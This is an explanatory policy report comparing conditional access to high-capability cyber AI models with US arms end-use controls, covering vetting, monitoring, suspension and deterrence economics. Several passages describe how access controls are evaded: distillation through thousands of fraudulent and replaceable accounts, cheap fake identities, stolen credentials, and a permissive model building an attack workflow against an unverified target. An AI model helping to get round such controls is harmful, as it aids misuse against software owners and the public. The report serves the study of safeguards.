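# Conditioning access to AI models on how recipients behave: can it work as a safety lever?

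## What it means to make access conditional

Access is conditional when a supplier grants, limits or withdraws it based on who the recipient is and what they do. The recipient may be a person, a company or a state. Governments have sold weapons on these terms for decades, and in 2026 AI companies began providing their models with the strongest hacking abilities on similar terms. Whether such conditions make anyone safer, and how, is an open question.

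A state that wants shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles from the United States signs an end-use agreement, a promise about what it will use the missiles for, who may hold them and how it will secure them. After delivery, US officials count the missiles by serial number every year. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the security firm CrowdStrike was one of eleven outside launch partners that still got access. They got it under what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "terms that restrict its uses to cybersecurity". CrowdStrike received a login rather than physical goods, but the two arrangements follow the same five steps.

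### The five steps

1. Screening. Before a US government-to-government sale, embassy officials have to assess whether the buyer can use the weapons for their intended purpose and protect sensitive technology, as GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, describes. AI companies use a know-your-customer check (KYC), meaning verification of a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. The idea comes from banking, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed it for firms that rent out computing power before AI companies applied it to users of their own models.

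2. Terms. For American arms these sit in a letter of offer and acceptance covering the particular items, or in a broader bilateral agreement. Some weapons get extra clauses: DSCA's *Note on Physical Security and Accountability Plans*, from the Pentagon agency that manages the transfers, added them for Javelin anti-tank missiles and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in one US aid programme. The closest thing to an end-use agreement in AI is OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which a company accepts before its staff can use OpenAI's restricted security capabilities.

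3. Monitoring. End-use monitoring means checking after the transfer whether the recipient is keeping the agreement. US law obliges the President to run such a programme, as DSCA notes in its manual, and the work can be very physical. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken. With a hosted model the supplier watches the traffic instead. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over Mythos Preview's use to pick out suspicious requests.

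4. Withdrawal. A state that substantially violates its agreement can lose its eligibility for further US weapons. OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

5. Restoration. Under US law a state stays ineligible until the President finds that the violation has stopped and has "satisfactory assurances" that it will not happen again. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to demand further documents or assurances before it lets access continue. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted security professionals looser safeguards, lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days but lays down no way back for a member removed for misconduct.

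The last step is easy to leave out when drafting a scheme, but a recipient who can never regain access has no reason to put things right after the first violation.

### Three ways to break the terms

US arms law sorts violations into three types: purpose, transfer and security. All three also apply to AI models, though the violations happen somewhat differently.

A purpose violation is use for a purpose the agreement does not allow. If the agreement does not specify purposes, the statute provides a default list of permitted ones, including internal security, legitimate self-defence and preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The agreement's wording can determine whether a use is a violation. In one case, an aircraft may have been used without authorisation, but the State Department told GAO that it had found no violation because the letter of offer and acceptance had never clearly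 limited what the aircraft was for.

For a model, the equivalent is forbidden use. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data, among other things, even for its most trusted security users. But a forbidden request can look just like a permitted one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could be for patching them or for breaking in. This is much of the reason to consider who is making the request.

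A transfer violation, or diversion, occurs when the recipient passes the goods to someone the supplier did not approve. Congress has treated shoulder-fired missiles as a special case. Under a 2007 provision printed in the U.S. Code (2022), a government that knowingly passes them to terrorists or to a state sponsor of terrorism loses US arms sales, export licences, military financing and all non-humanitarian aid. The President can waive the penalty by certifying that continued supply is important to national security.

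With a model, diversion means sharing or reselling access. OpenAI forbids customers to share or sell the restricted capabilities without its written consent. Anthropic may remove participants who use its programme to serve outside customers without explicit approval. A middle option, with no good counterpart in missiles, is to share the model's results without sharing access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the customer gets a suggested patch or a security alert and never prompts the model. Anthropic argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

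A security violation is a failure to keep the goods safe, and a recipient can commit one in good faith. The State Department recorded a security violation when one partner moved American fighter jets to bases that the US government had not approved. For AI models, the equivalent is a lost or stolen credential, such as a password or the key a program uses to reach the model. Stolen credentials are harder to notice than stolen missiles, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. OpenAI therefore requires customers to report suspected unauthorised use immediately, and Anthropic requires any keys to expire within seven days so that a stolen one soon stops working.

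The threshold for punishment also differs. Under arms law, a state loses eligibility only if its violation is "substantial", either in the quantities involved or in the gravity of its consequences. The two AI companies have set no such threshold, so they can act on a small breach, though they may not do so in practice.

### Structured access, and what a supplier can switch off

Around 2020, the debate over dangerous AI research was mostly about whether a laboratory should release its code and trained model or hold them back. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed another option, in which a developer lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them a copy. This would keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving the safe uses open. For this to work, the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering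 it to get round the restrictions.

Shevlane's reasoning depends on the difference between sharing information and lending a tool. A developer cannot take back information it has shared, and whoever has that information can pass it on at almost no cost. If a tool stays on the developer's own computers, the developer can set rules for its use, watch whether users follow them and block those who do not. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane contrasted this with open-sourcing, where anyone may download a copy.

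The controlled service is usually an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model running on computers that the supplier or its cloud partner controls. Each request includes a credential, which the supplier's system checks before running the model and returning an answer. The user never receives the trained parameters that make the model work, and the supplier can record requests, refuse them or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model themselves. Someone with a copy can use it offline, retrain it to remove its safeguards and give it to others, and the original developer cannot disable it remotely.

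A delivered missile is closer to the downloaded model, since the supplier cannot turn it off either. The United States punishes a violator by withholding the next delivery. That may hurt a state that depends on American spare parts and ammunition, but do very little to one with large stocks. Downloaded weights are worse than missiles in this respect, because a model can be copied without limit, while a state that gives away a missile no longer has it. Similarly, *Oversight for Frontier AI* points out that a government can suspend rented computing power at any time but cannot do so with chips already sold.

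An AI developer can cut off and restore access to a model that customers already use, which an arms exporter cannot do with weapons it has delivered. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic disabled both for all users. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the government had approved it, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

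Withdrawing access does not undo what has already happened. A user who has found a flaw in someone's software still knows about it and still has any attack code the model wrote. A recipient may also have saved enough of the model's answers to train another model on them, a process called distillation, which can copy part of the original model's ability.

Many arrangements fall between a full copy and a bare interface, and their effects are less clear than those of the two extremes. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, argued that a model's risks depend heavily on who has access and what kind, and that the consequences of different kinds of access were still poorly understood. They wanted the subject to become its own field of study.

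### Four ways conditions could produce safety

Suppose that 1,000 firms apply for a model with strong hacking abilities, and that 20 of them would misuse it. The supplier turns away 100 applicants, including 15 of the 20. (The numbers are invented, to keep four different effects apart.)

The first effect is selection. Of the 900 firms admitted, 5 would misuse the model, so the share of bad recipients has fallen from 2% to about 0.6%.

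Denial is the safety gained because misusers lack the capability, whatever their intentions. It concerns the 15 misusers outside, and its effect depends on what else they can get. If they can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, the supplier has fewer misusers among its customers, but there are still 20 in the world. Denial can also be temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If so, keeping the model from attackers mainly gives defenders time to patch.

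Now suppose 3 of the 5 bad recipients hold back because they need the model for their ordinary business and fear losing it. This is inducement, the safety gained when a recipient behaves better in order to keep access. It can also work on careless recipients, who may guard their credentials more closely. The strength of the inducement depends on the supplier's leverage, which is how much worse off the recipient would be if it lost access and had to turn to its next-best alternative.

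The remaining 2 go ahead, and the supplier may see them do it. It can then close their accounts, though this denies them access only after the misuse has begun. It also learns what misuse looks like and can use that to build better safeguards for the next model. It learns from honest users too. Anthropic said its findings on Mythos Preview would inform later releases and their safeguards, and OpenAI expected to revise its own scheme based on what early participants did.

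An outsider who sees only that 2 of 900 users misused their access cannot tell how much of the low misuse is due to screening and how much to the threat of losing access. Vetted users may have behaved well anyway, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that conditions improve behaviour. It would be stronger evidence if recipients changed their conduct when the conditions changed.

Mythos Preview is a useful case because it was an unusually pure form of conditional access. Anthropic denied access to everyone except its chosen partners. Its classifiers monitored for dangerous requests but did not block them, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. Because the controls did not stop partners from misusing the model in advance, safety depended on Anthropic having chosen them well, on what they stood to lose, and on Anthropic noticing misuse in time.

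### Status and conduct

Access can be conditional on a recipient's status, such as nationality, ownership or profession, or on its conduct, meaning what it does. One test is whether the recipient would lose access by behaving differently while remaining the same person or company. If so, the condition is on conduct; otherwise it is on status.

The June 2026 directive set a condition based only on status, since a foreign national could not satisfy it by being careful. The 2007 missile provision is mostly about conduct but, like many conditions, also involves status. It penalises a government for knowingly handing over the missiles, and part of the test is whether the recipient is on a list of state sponsors of terrorism. That status itself depends on past conduct, because governments are put on the list for repeatedly supporting terrorism.

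Schemes that sound behavioural often test mostly applicants' status when they apply. OpenAI calls its programme "an identity and trust-based framework", and identity is much easier to check than trust. For penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, Anthropic accepts industry accreditation. Smaller firms can instead provide a combination of evidence that includes a business registration at least a year old, staff with recognised certificates, and a recent work contract, test report or client reference. The last of these requirements gets closer to conduct, but it mainly shows that the firm does security work and is weaker evidence that the firm stayed within its authorisation.

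Status checks can still support selection and denial, but they can do little for inducement, because a firm that has shown its certificate has nothing further to gain from behaving well. Inducement requires rules about conduct after admission and someone to check that firms follow them. Both companies' programmes have such rules on paper, but if nobody looked for breaches, the programmes would in practice only check a firm's status and take its promise to follow the rules.

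Some conduct rules can be checked without an investigation, and most of these concern account security. Since September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, or return to the ordinary level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic limits the number of approved users in its higher tiers. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds the limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back under. A supplier cannot use a simple count to check whether a penetration test had the system owner's permission.

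## When the threat of losing access is enough to change conduct

Even if a supplier has conduct rules and checks them, a recipient may gain more by breaking a rule than it expects to lose. The usual way to compare the two comes from the economics of crime, where Gary Becker suggested that the ordinary analysis of choice can explain crime without a special theory of criminals. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) gives Becker's expected loss from committing a crime as the probability of getting caught times the severity of the punishment. Under conditional access, the punishment is some months without the weapons or the model, so the recipient has to work out what access during those months is worth.

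### What the recipient stands to lose

Suppose a recipient could gain g from a single violation, perhaps by reselling access or by using a weapon where the agreement forbids it. The supplier detects the violation and attributes it to the right recipient with probability p. If it does, it withdraws access with probability q. A violator therefore loses access with probability p × q.

Let s be the supplier's leverage per month, its advantage over the recipient's next-best alternative. A suspension of k months costs the recipient s in each of those months, but later months count for less, since the recipient may be impatient or may no longer need the model by then. The discount factor d captures this. A benefit next month is worth d times the same benefit today, a benefit in two months is worth d² times, and so on. The total loss is

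L = s × (d + d² + … + d^k) = s × d(1 − d^k)/(1 − d)

and the recipient complies if

g < p × q × L.

In an invented example with s = 10, d = 0.95 and k = 12, L is about 87 (it would be 120 without discounting). If p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.4 × 87, or about 35, so the threat deters any violation worth less than that. Each of the other rows below changes one thing from this baseline.

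| Illustrative case | p | q | L | Deters gains up to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.8 | 87 | 35 |
| Supplier rarely withdraws access | 0.5 | 0.1 | 87 | 4 |
| Close alternative (s = 2) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 17 | 7 |
| User can replace a banned account for 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

The terms multiply, so a supplier that is very weak on one gains little by improving another. In the second row, perfect detection would raise the figure only from 4 to 9.

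The closest earlier version of this formula is in Shapiro and Stiglitz's *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), which models employers who cannot watch their workers all the time. In the model, a worker makes an effort only if the chance of being caught slacking, times the value of what the worker would lose if dismissed, is at least as large as the effort saved. If dismissed workers could immediately find equally good jobs, they would lose nothing and everyone would slack.

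### A state, a company and a throwaway account

For a state that buys weapons, s can be very large. Jenkins (2019), in *Arming Strategies and State Behavior*, notes that modern weapons need maintenance, munitions, parts and upgrades for decades, and that the original seller is best placed to provide them. A low q is more likely to weaken the threat, as in the second row. A state that hosts the seller's bases or fights its enemies may reasonably expect the seller to overlook a violation. The formula uses the recipient's own estimate of q, so a stern clause in the agreement adds little if the buyer does not believe it.

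A buyer can also reduce s in advance. Jenkins argues that states that fear abandonment spread their purchases over several suppliers or build weapons at home, even though this makes their militaries less integrated and less effective. In July 2019, Turkey took delivery of a Russian air-defence system although the United States, its main supplier, had warned that Turkey would lose access to the F-35 fighter as a result. Turkey still needed American parts for its existing aircraft, but the purchase shows that a buyer may knowingly accept a large loss for independence.

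A large company using an AI model is closer to the third row. The supplier knows who the company is and can close its account without causing a diplomatic crisis, so q may be high. The company's loss then depends mostly on how good rival models are and how much work it takes to switch, but also on whether the rivals know about the ban. Shapiro and Stiglitz assumed that dismissal carries no stigma with the next employer. If AI suppliers refused each other's banned customers, s would be much larger, at least for capabilities that no open-weight model offers.

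The fourth row is the throwaway account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI laboratories that collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The problem was L more than detection, because Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China, so the laboratories had no legitimate account to lose, and the fraudulent ones were expendable. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular laboratory with high confidence.

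Part of the price of a new identity can be measured. Over the year to July 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan to get a fake account through a text-message check, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The prices cover social media and commercial platforms generally, and they exclude any payment card or identity document that an AI company might also require. Still, a check that costs a few cents to pass will add almost nothing to deterrence.

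Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when everyone can change names for free. Cooperation survives if newcomers have to accept bad treatment until they have a record, because an established name is then worth keeping. An AI supplier could do this by giving new accounts weaker capabilities. This also penalizes honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick proved that once players make occasional mistakes, no arrangement with free name changes can do much better. They proposed a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym they can't replace, without revealing who they are. If an AI supplier required one, a ban would hurt even an anonymous user.

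### Whether the supplier will carry out the threat

q depends on whether the supplier chooses to act. It will withdraw access only if withdrawing would hurt it less than tolerating the violation. Withdrawing means losing revenue and cooperation, and perhaps losing the customer to a rival for good. Tolerating the violation exposes the supplier to further harm and liability, and shows other recipients that they can do the same.

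In the baseline case, a supplier that earns 5 a month from the recipient would lose about 44 in discounted revenue from a 12-month suspension. Unless it expects to lose more than that by tolerating the conduct, the threat is a bluff, and a recipient that can do the same calculation will treat q as close to zero.

*Smart Conditions* (Dalton, 2016) describes the same problem in US military aid. If Washington cuts off a partner, it may lose influence over everything else it wants from that partner, but it can hardly press for reform if it overlooks the partner's conduct and keeps the aid flowing. Dalton adds that reducing aid may make it less effective as leverage. In the terms used here, s shrinks when the recipient finds a substitute during the suspension.

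A longer suspension can deter less if the supplier is less likely to impose it, even though in Becker's theory rare but severe punishments are more cost-effective than likely but mild ones. Doubling the suspension to 24 months raises L from 87 to about 135. But if the longer suspension costs the supplier so much that q drops from 0.8 to 0.4, the threat only deters misconduct that gains the recipient up to 27, down from 35. Later evidence on crime also weighs against severity. According to the same Michigan account, Michael Mueller-Smith found that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals. A long exclusion from a model is much milder than prison, but it too could push a recipient towards suppliers with no conditions.

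Padró i Miquel and Yared formally analysed how long a punishment should last in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*. In their model, a government relies on a local authority to prevent riots or terrorism, and can punish failure with a military intervention that hurts both sides. If the government could bind itself in advance, the best threat would be a permanent intervention. Since it cannot, it will carry out a punishment that also hurts itself only if cooperation resumes afterwards, and the harsher the punishment, the sooner cooperation has to resume. The government goes through with the punishment because it knows the local authority would otherwise stop making an effort. A supplier that deals with the same recipients for years is in a similar position, but one that is about to lose the customer anyway has much less reason to enforce its conditions.

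### Why complying has to be worthwhile

The formula assumes that a recipient which complies keeps its access. If it might be cut off anyway, deterrence depends on how much compliance lowers the probability of losing access. Suppose a violator loses access with probability 0.4 and a complier with probability 0.3. The threat then deters violations that would gain the recipient up to 0.1 × 87, or about 9. If the two probabilities are equal, the threat deters no violations, however much a suspension would harm the recipient.

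Thomas Schelling argued that a military threat such as "One more step and I shoot" works only with the implicit promise "And if you stop I won't". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, who quote this example in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes the threat more believable and the promise less so, which means a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. In their survey experiment, Americans considering a hypothetical dispute with China were more willing to accept its demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less so, while a history of restraint made the assurances more credible. Because the participants were members of the public imagining a crisis, the experiment is better evidence for the reasoning than for how governments behave.

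The historical cases in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear coercion, support the same conclusion. It cites counts in which US threats succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time. In the 1990s, Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions on them. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. The book gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. One of them, that more than one party may be able to punish the target, applies directly to AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost two models because of a government order, regardless of their own conduct.

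Such a risk has the same effect as a lower discount factor, because the recipient may lose future access even if it behaves well. If a recipient in the baseline case believes there is a 10% chance each month of permanently losing access for outside reasons, L falls from 87 to about 50, and the threat deters misconduct that would gain the recipient up to 20.

After a violation, the prospect of regaining access gives the recipient a reason to fix what went wrong. A recipient facing 12 months without access would pay up to about 78 to return after one month, so the supplier can ask for quite expensive repairs, such as new security controls or an outside audit. But an easy return weakens the original threat. If the repairs cost only 5, the whole penalty is one lost month plus the 5, which deters only violations that would gain the recipient up to about 6. The supplier therefore has to make restoration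 possible but keep it expensive enough to deter violations.

Some demands fail even when the supplier can see everything. Powell (2019), in *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, considers an agent asked to solve a problem in a way that leaves it with a permanent cost and less power to retaliate if the principal stops paying. His main example is Pakistan, from which the United States began withholding security assistance in January 2018, pending decisive action against the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network. A former US ambassador said Pakistan feared that it would make an enemy of the Taliban and the Americans would then leave. In the simple formula, a patient recipient is easier to deter because it cares more about lost months. In Powell's model, a patient recipient also gives more weight to the permanent cost, and the effort that the principal can induce shrinks towards zero. It is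 therefore probably easier to get a recipient to refrain from something month by month than to get it to make a change it cannot reverse, such as dropping all other suppliers.

### Recipients the formula fits badly

The formula covers a single violation, but the result is the same if the same opportunity comes up every month. A recipient that would not commit the violation once would not do it repeatedly, and one that would commit it continues until the supplier cuts it off. On average, that takes twenty violations if p × q is 0.05 and two or three if it is 0.4, though even two may be enough to cause serious harm if the model can break into computer systems.

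Opportunities for misuse are rarely equal, though, and a recipient can behave well for years while waiting for a large one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this with sellers whose good reputation brings them more business, which gives them more to lose but also more to steal. The same applies when an AI supplier gives its most trusted users its most dangerous capabilities. If s and g both double, the user is as tempted as before.

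A company or a state also has more than one decision-maker. Suppose an employee could gain 5 by misusing the firm's access and would personally bear 5% of the firm's loss. The firm's expected loss is 35, but the employee's is less than 2, so the employee still gains from misuse. The threat can still work indirectly if it makes the firm supervise its staff. For states, *Proxy Wars* by Eli Berman and David Lake examined nine cases and found that proxies typically comply when the rewards and punishments are tailored to their domestic politics, according to a summary by IGCC, a University of California research institute. A supplier would have to know who inside the recipient decides, and what that person would lose.

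Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence by making good behaviour less safe. If the supplier wrongly blames a compliant recipient with probability f, the condition becomes g < (p − f) × q × L, and with f = 0.1 the baseline figure drops from 35 to 28. Honest recipients may also leave. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026), which models penalties for the operators of shared computer networks, includes the expected loss from false penalties in an honest operator's decision to stay. Some unfair punishment may be unavoidable. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the government cannot tell negligence from bad luck, but it has to punish serious failures to keep the local authority working. In equilibrium the authority does make the effort, so it is punished only when it is unlucky.

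The threat of losing access cannot deter an attacker who needs access only once. Shapiro and Stiglitz noted that a worker who is leaving anyway "might as well cheat", and this attacker always intends to leave. Future months of access are worth nothing to it, so L is zero and no values of p and q will help. The supplier would need some other penalty. Schlicht's *Dismissal vs. Fines as a Discipline Device* (1985), a comment on Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, compares fines with dismissal, and Gatta and colleagues consider a stake that the seller forfeits for misconduct. To deter a gain of 100 at p × q = 0.4, the stake would have to exceed 250. Many honest small firms could not afford that much, and an attacker using stolen credentials would be risking someone else's money. The supplier has to rely on denial against such an attacker, either refusing it access at the start or blocking the dangerous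 request.

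## Checking recipients before access is granted

An attacker who needs access only once doesn't fear losing it, so the supplier has to identify them when they apply. Arms exporters investigate a few hundred doubtful deals a year, often in person. AI companies check everyone who applies for their restricted models, but mostly through documents and online forms.

### How the United States checks commercial arms buyers

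An American company generally needs a State Department licence to sell weapons abroad. The department screens the foreign parties, including middlemen, against a watch list. It can then order closer checks under Blue Lantern, its programme for monitoring the end use of commercial arms exports. Embassy staff do most of these checks, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

Officials can carry out checks at three points. Before granting a licence, they try to confirm that the buyer is genuine and the deal legitimate. After granting it, they can check again before the goods leave, which is the last chance to stop a bad shipment. After delivery, they look at whether the recipient is using, holding and securing the goods as agreed.

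According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the State Department's annual report for fiscal year 2025, the watch list covered about 295,000 entities, and officials reviewed 173,514 name matches against it. They began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. Of the more than 350 cases they closed, 27% ended unfavourably.

The commonest reason was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had derogatory information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable. In 20 they could not confirm that the goods had been ordered or received, in 9 they could not confirm that the foreign party existed, and in 5 the recipient lacked secure storage. (That makes 118, while 27% of 350 is about 95, so some cases presumably had more than one reason.)

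A quarter is probably too high an estimate of the share of American arms exports that are diverted. The department uses the watch list to pick deals for checking, so the checked deals are probably more suspicious than average. An unfavourable result also often means only that officials could not confirm something. A company that refuses a visit may be hiding a resale, or it may not want foreign officials in its warehouse. In fiscal year 2022, 67 of 226 closed cases were unfavourable, but according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg the department documented no indications of diversion. It did count three unauthorised re-exports or retransfers, which would be diversion in the sense used here.

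For the same reason, the rate is a poor guide to whether buyers are improving. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that it was above a third in 2024. It then fell to 27% in a year when the department began about a third more checks, and officials may have extended them to less suspicious deals. The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia jumped from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only 4% of the checks begun.

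Past conduct counts in this system. After an unfavourable check, the State Department may deny the application, remove a party from the licence, refer the case to its compliance office or update the watch list. A buyer that refused a visit can therefore expect more difficulty with its next application, even through a different exporter. The department also shares the list with the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, so a bad record at State can count against the buyer at Commerce.

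### Guns sold to resellers

Checking a buyer is much less useful when the buyer plans to resell the goods. In March 2020 the US government moved control of most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearm exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. State had limited each licence to one end user, while Commerce could allow several. GAO compared the three fiscal years before the move with three years after it and found that the value of these exports rose only 7%, from $960 million to $1.03 billion. But sales to resellers grew substantially, particularly in countries that the two departments later identified as high-risk for diversion or misuse.

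The audit shows that checks were limited where the risk was growing, though it doesn't show that the transfer caused the shift. Commerce relies mainly on export control officers posted abroad, but it had no dedicated staff for end-use checks in the high-risk regions. It could ask its trade-promotion service to do the checks instead. An official there might introduce an American gunmaker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor, knowing that a bad result could restrict the sales. GAO found no guidance on how to keep the two jobs separate.

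Even a competent check may cover only one party in a supply chain. Officials who check a freight forwarder, for example, may establish that it passes goods on properly without learning where the goods end up.

Commerce stopped issuing many of these licences in October 2023, after finding several cases of lawfully exported guns being diverted or misused. In one case, a gun licensed for one country was taken into a neighbouring country and used in a political assassination. Under new rules in May 2024, Commerce would by default refuse any sale to a non-government buyer in 36 high-risk countries, unless the exporter could show that the particular deal was not a substantial risk. It also cut the normal life of a firearms licence from four years to one, because conditions abroad can change quickly. The shorter term is relevant to AI too, because an applicant's ownership, staff and security can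 change after a company has approved it.

Screening governments can keep out the worst recipients, but it often does little to influence those that pass. In *Foreign Policy in Transition?* (2005), Shannon Lindsey Blanton found that a state's human rights record affected whether it was eligible for US arms but not how much it then received. If so, a government that narrowly failed to qualify had some reason to improve, but one that already qualified would not get more weapons by treating its citizens better.

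### OpenAI's tiers

AI companies give some recipients more access than others. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards could interrupt honest security work, but individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer interruptions. Organisations that wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

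In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria such as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which it could automate over time.

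In the same announcement, OpenAI warned of extra limits where it cannot see how customers use the model. One example is zero data retention, where the supplier keeps no record of prompts and answers. Another is access through someone else's platform, where OpenAI may know little about the user or the purpose. These limits are sensible, because a supplier that can't monitor customers after granting access relies almost entirely on its initial choice of customers.

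In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level filters from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model itself still refuses some requests. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for tasks such as finding unknown flaws and chaining them into an attack. Members of the older programme need separate approval for Red.

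OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a measurement of how much hangs on that approval. OpenAI gave the models a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. On requests like these, a misuser who slips into Blue has gained almost nothing, while one who slips into Red has gained nearly everything. (Blue does help more with ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware, so wrongly admitting someone to it isn't free.)

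OpenAI verifies users' identities but has to trust them about much of their purpose. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asked the model to test an exploit on a live target. The version for ordinary trusted members offered a defensive alternative, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack workflow. Nothing in the request established that the user was allowed to attack that machine. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

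Account security is partly a promise as well. Under the May rules, an organisation could simply attest that its own sign-on system resists phishing.

### Anthropic's hand-picked partners and their successors

Anthropic instead began by choosing the recipients itself. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

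An attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to think that giving them access would do a lot of good, but it is weaker evidence that they are safe recipients. A company that runs a power grid may have careless staff, as any other company may. Still, well-known institutions are easy to identify and have a lot to lose, which may be about as much assurance as a supplier can expect in the first few weeks of a dangerous new model.

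But choosing partners by hand doesn't scale to the hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By October 2026, its main route to access was the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers all include Mythos models. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and exploit development and is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. Glasswing members move into this top tier without a new approval for current models.

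An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Red Team applicants need further proof, and established testing firms can choose among several kinds. One is a recent CVE credit, which is public acknowledgement for a flaw listed in the main catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It is one of the few items on the list that bear on conduct, because it suggests that the firm helped get at least one flaw disclosed, though the firm may have kept others to itself.

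Anthropic relies on applicants' own statements for much of the rest. It asks Red Team organisations to attest that they run background checks, control outbound network traffic and use company-controlled devices. In-house teams also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That last promise matters most, and an outsider would find it very hard to check.

### Ownership

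Some applicants are refused because of who owns them, however good their evidence is. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in unsupported countries, such as China, to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. The ban therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if the subsidiary has never misused a model.

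The argument for this rule is that a government may be able to force a company to hand over what it has. In that case the company's honesty offers little protection, and checking its past conduct would not reveal this risk. Anthropic gives similar grounds for refusing applicants to its cyber programme, namely the risks that capabilities could be diverted or that someone could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

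An ownership rule applies to harmless firms as well as dangerous ones, and it gives firms a reason to hide who owns them. The supplier has to trace shareholdings through several countries, and a business registration number alone won't show who controls the parent company. The rule probably works best on large companies with public accounts, which are also the ones most worried about being caught.

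### Biology

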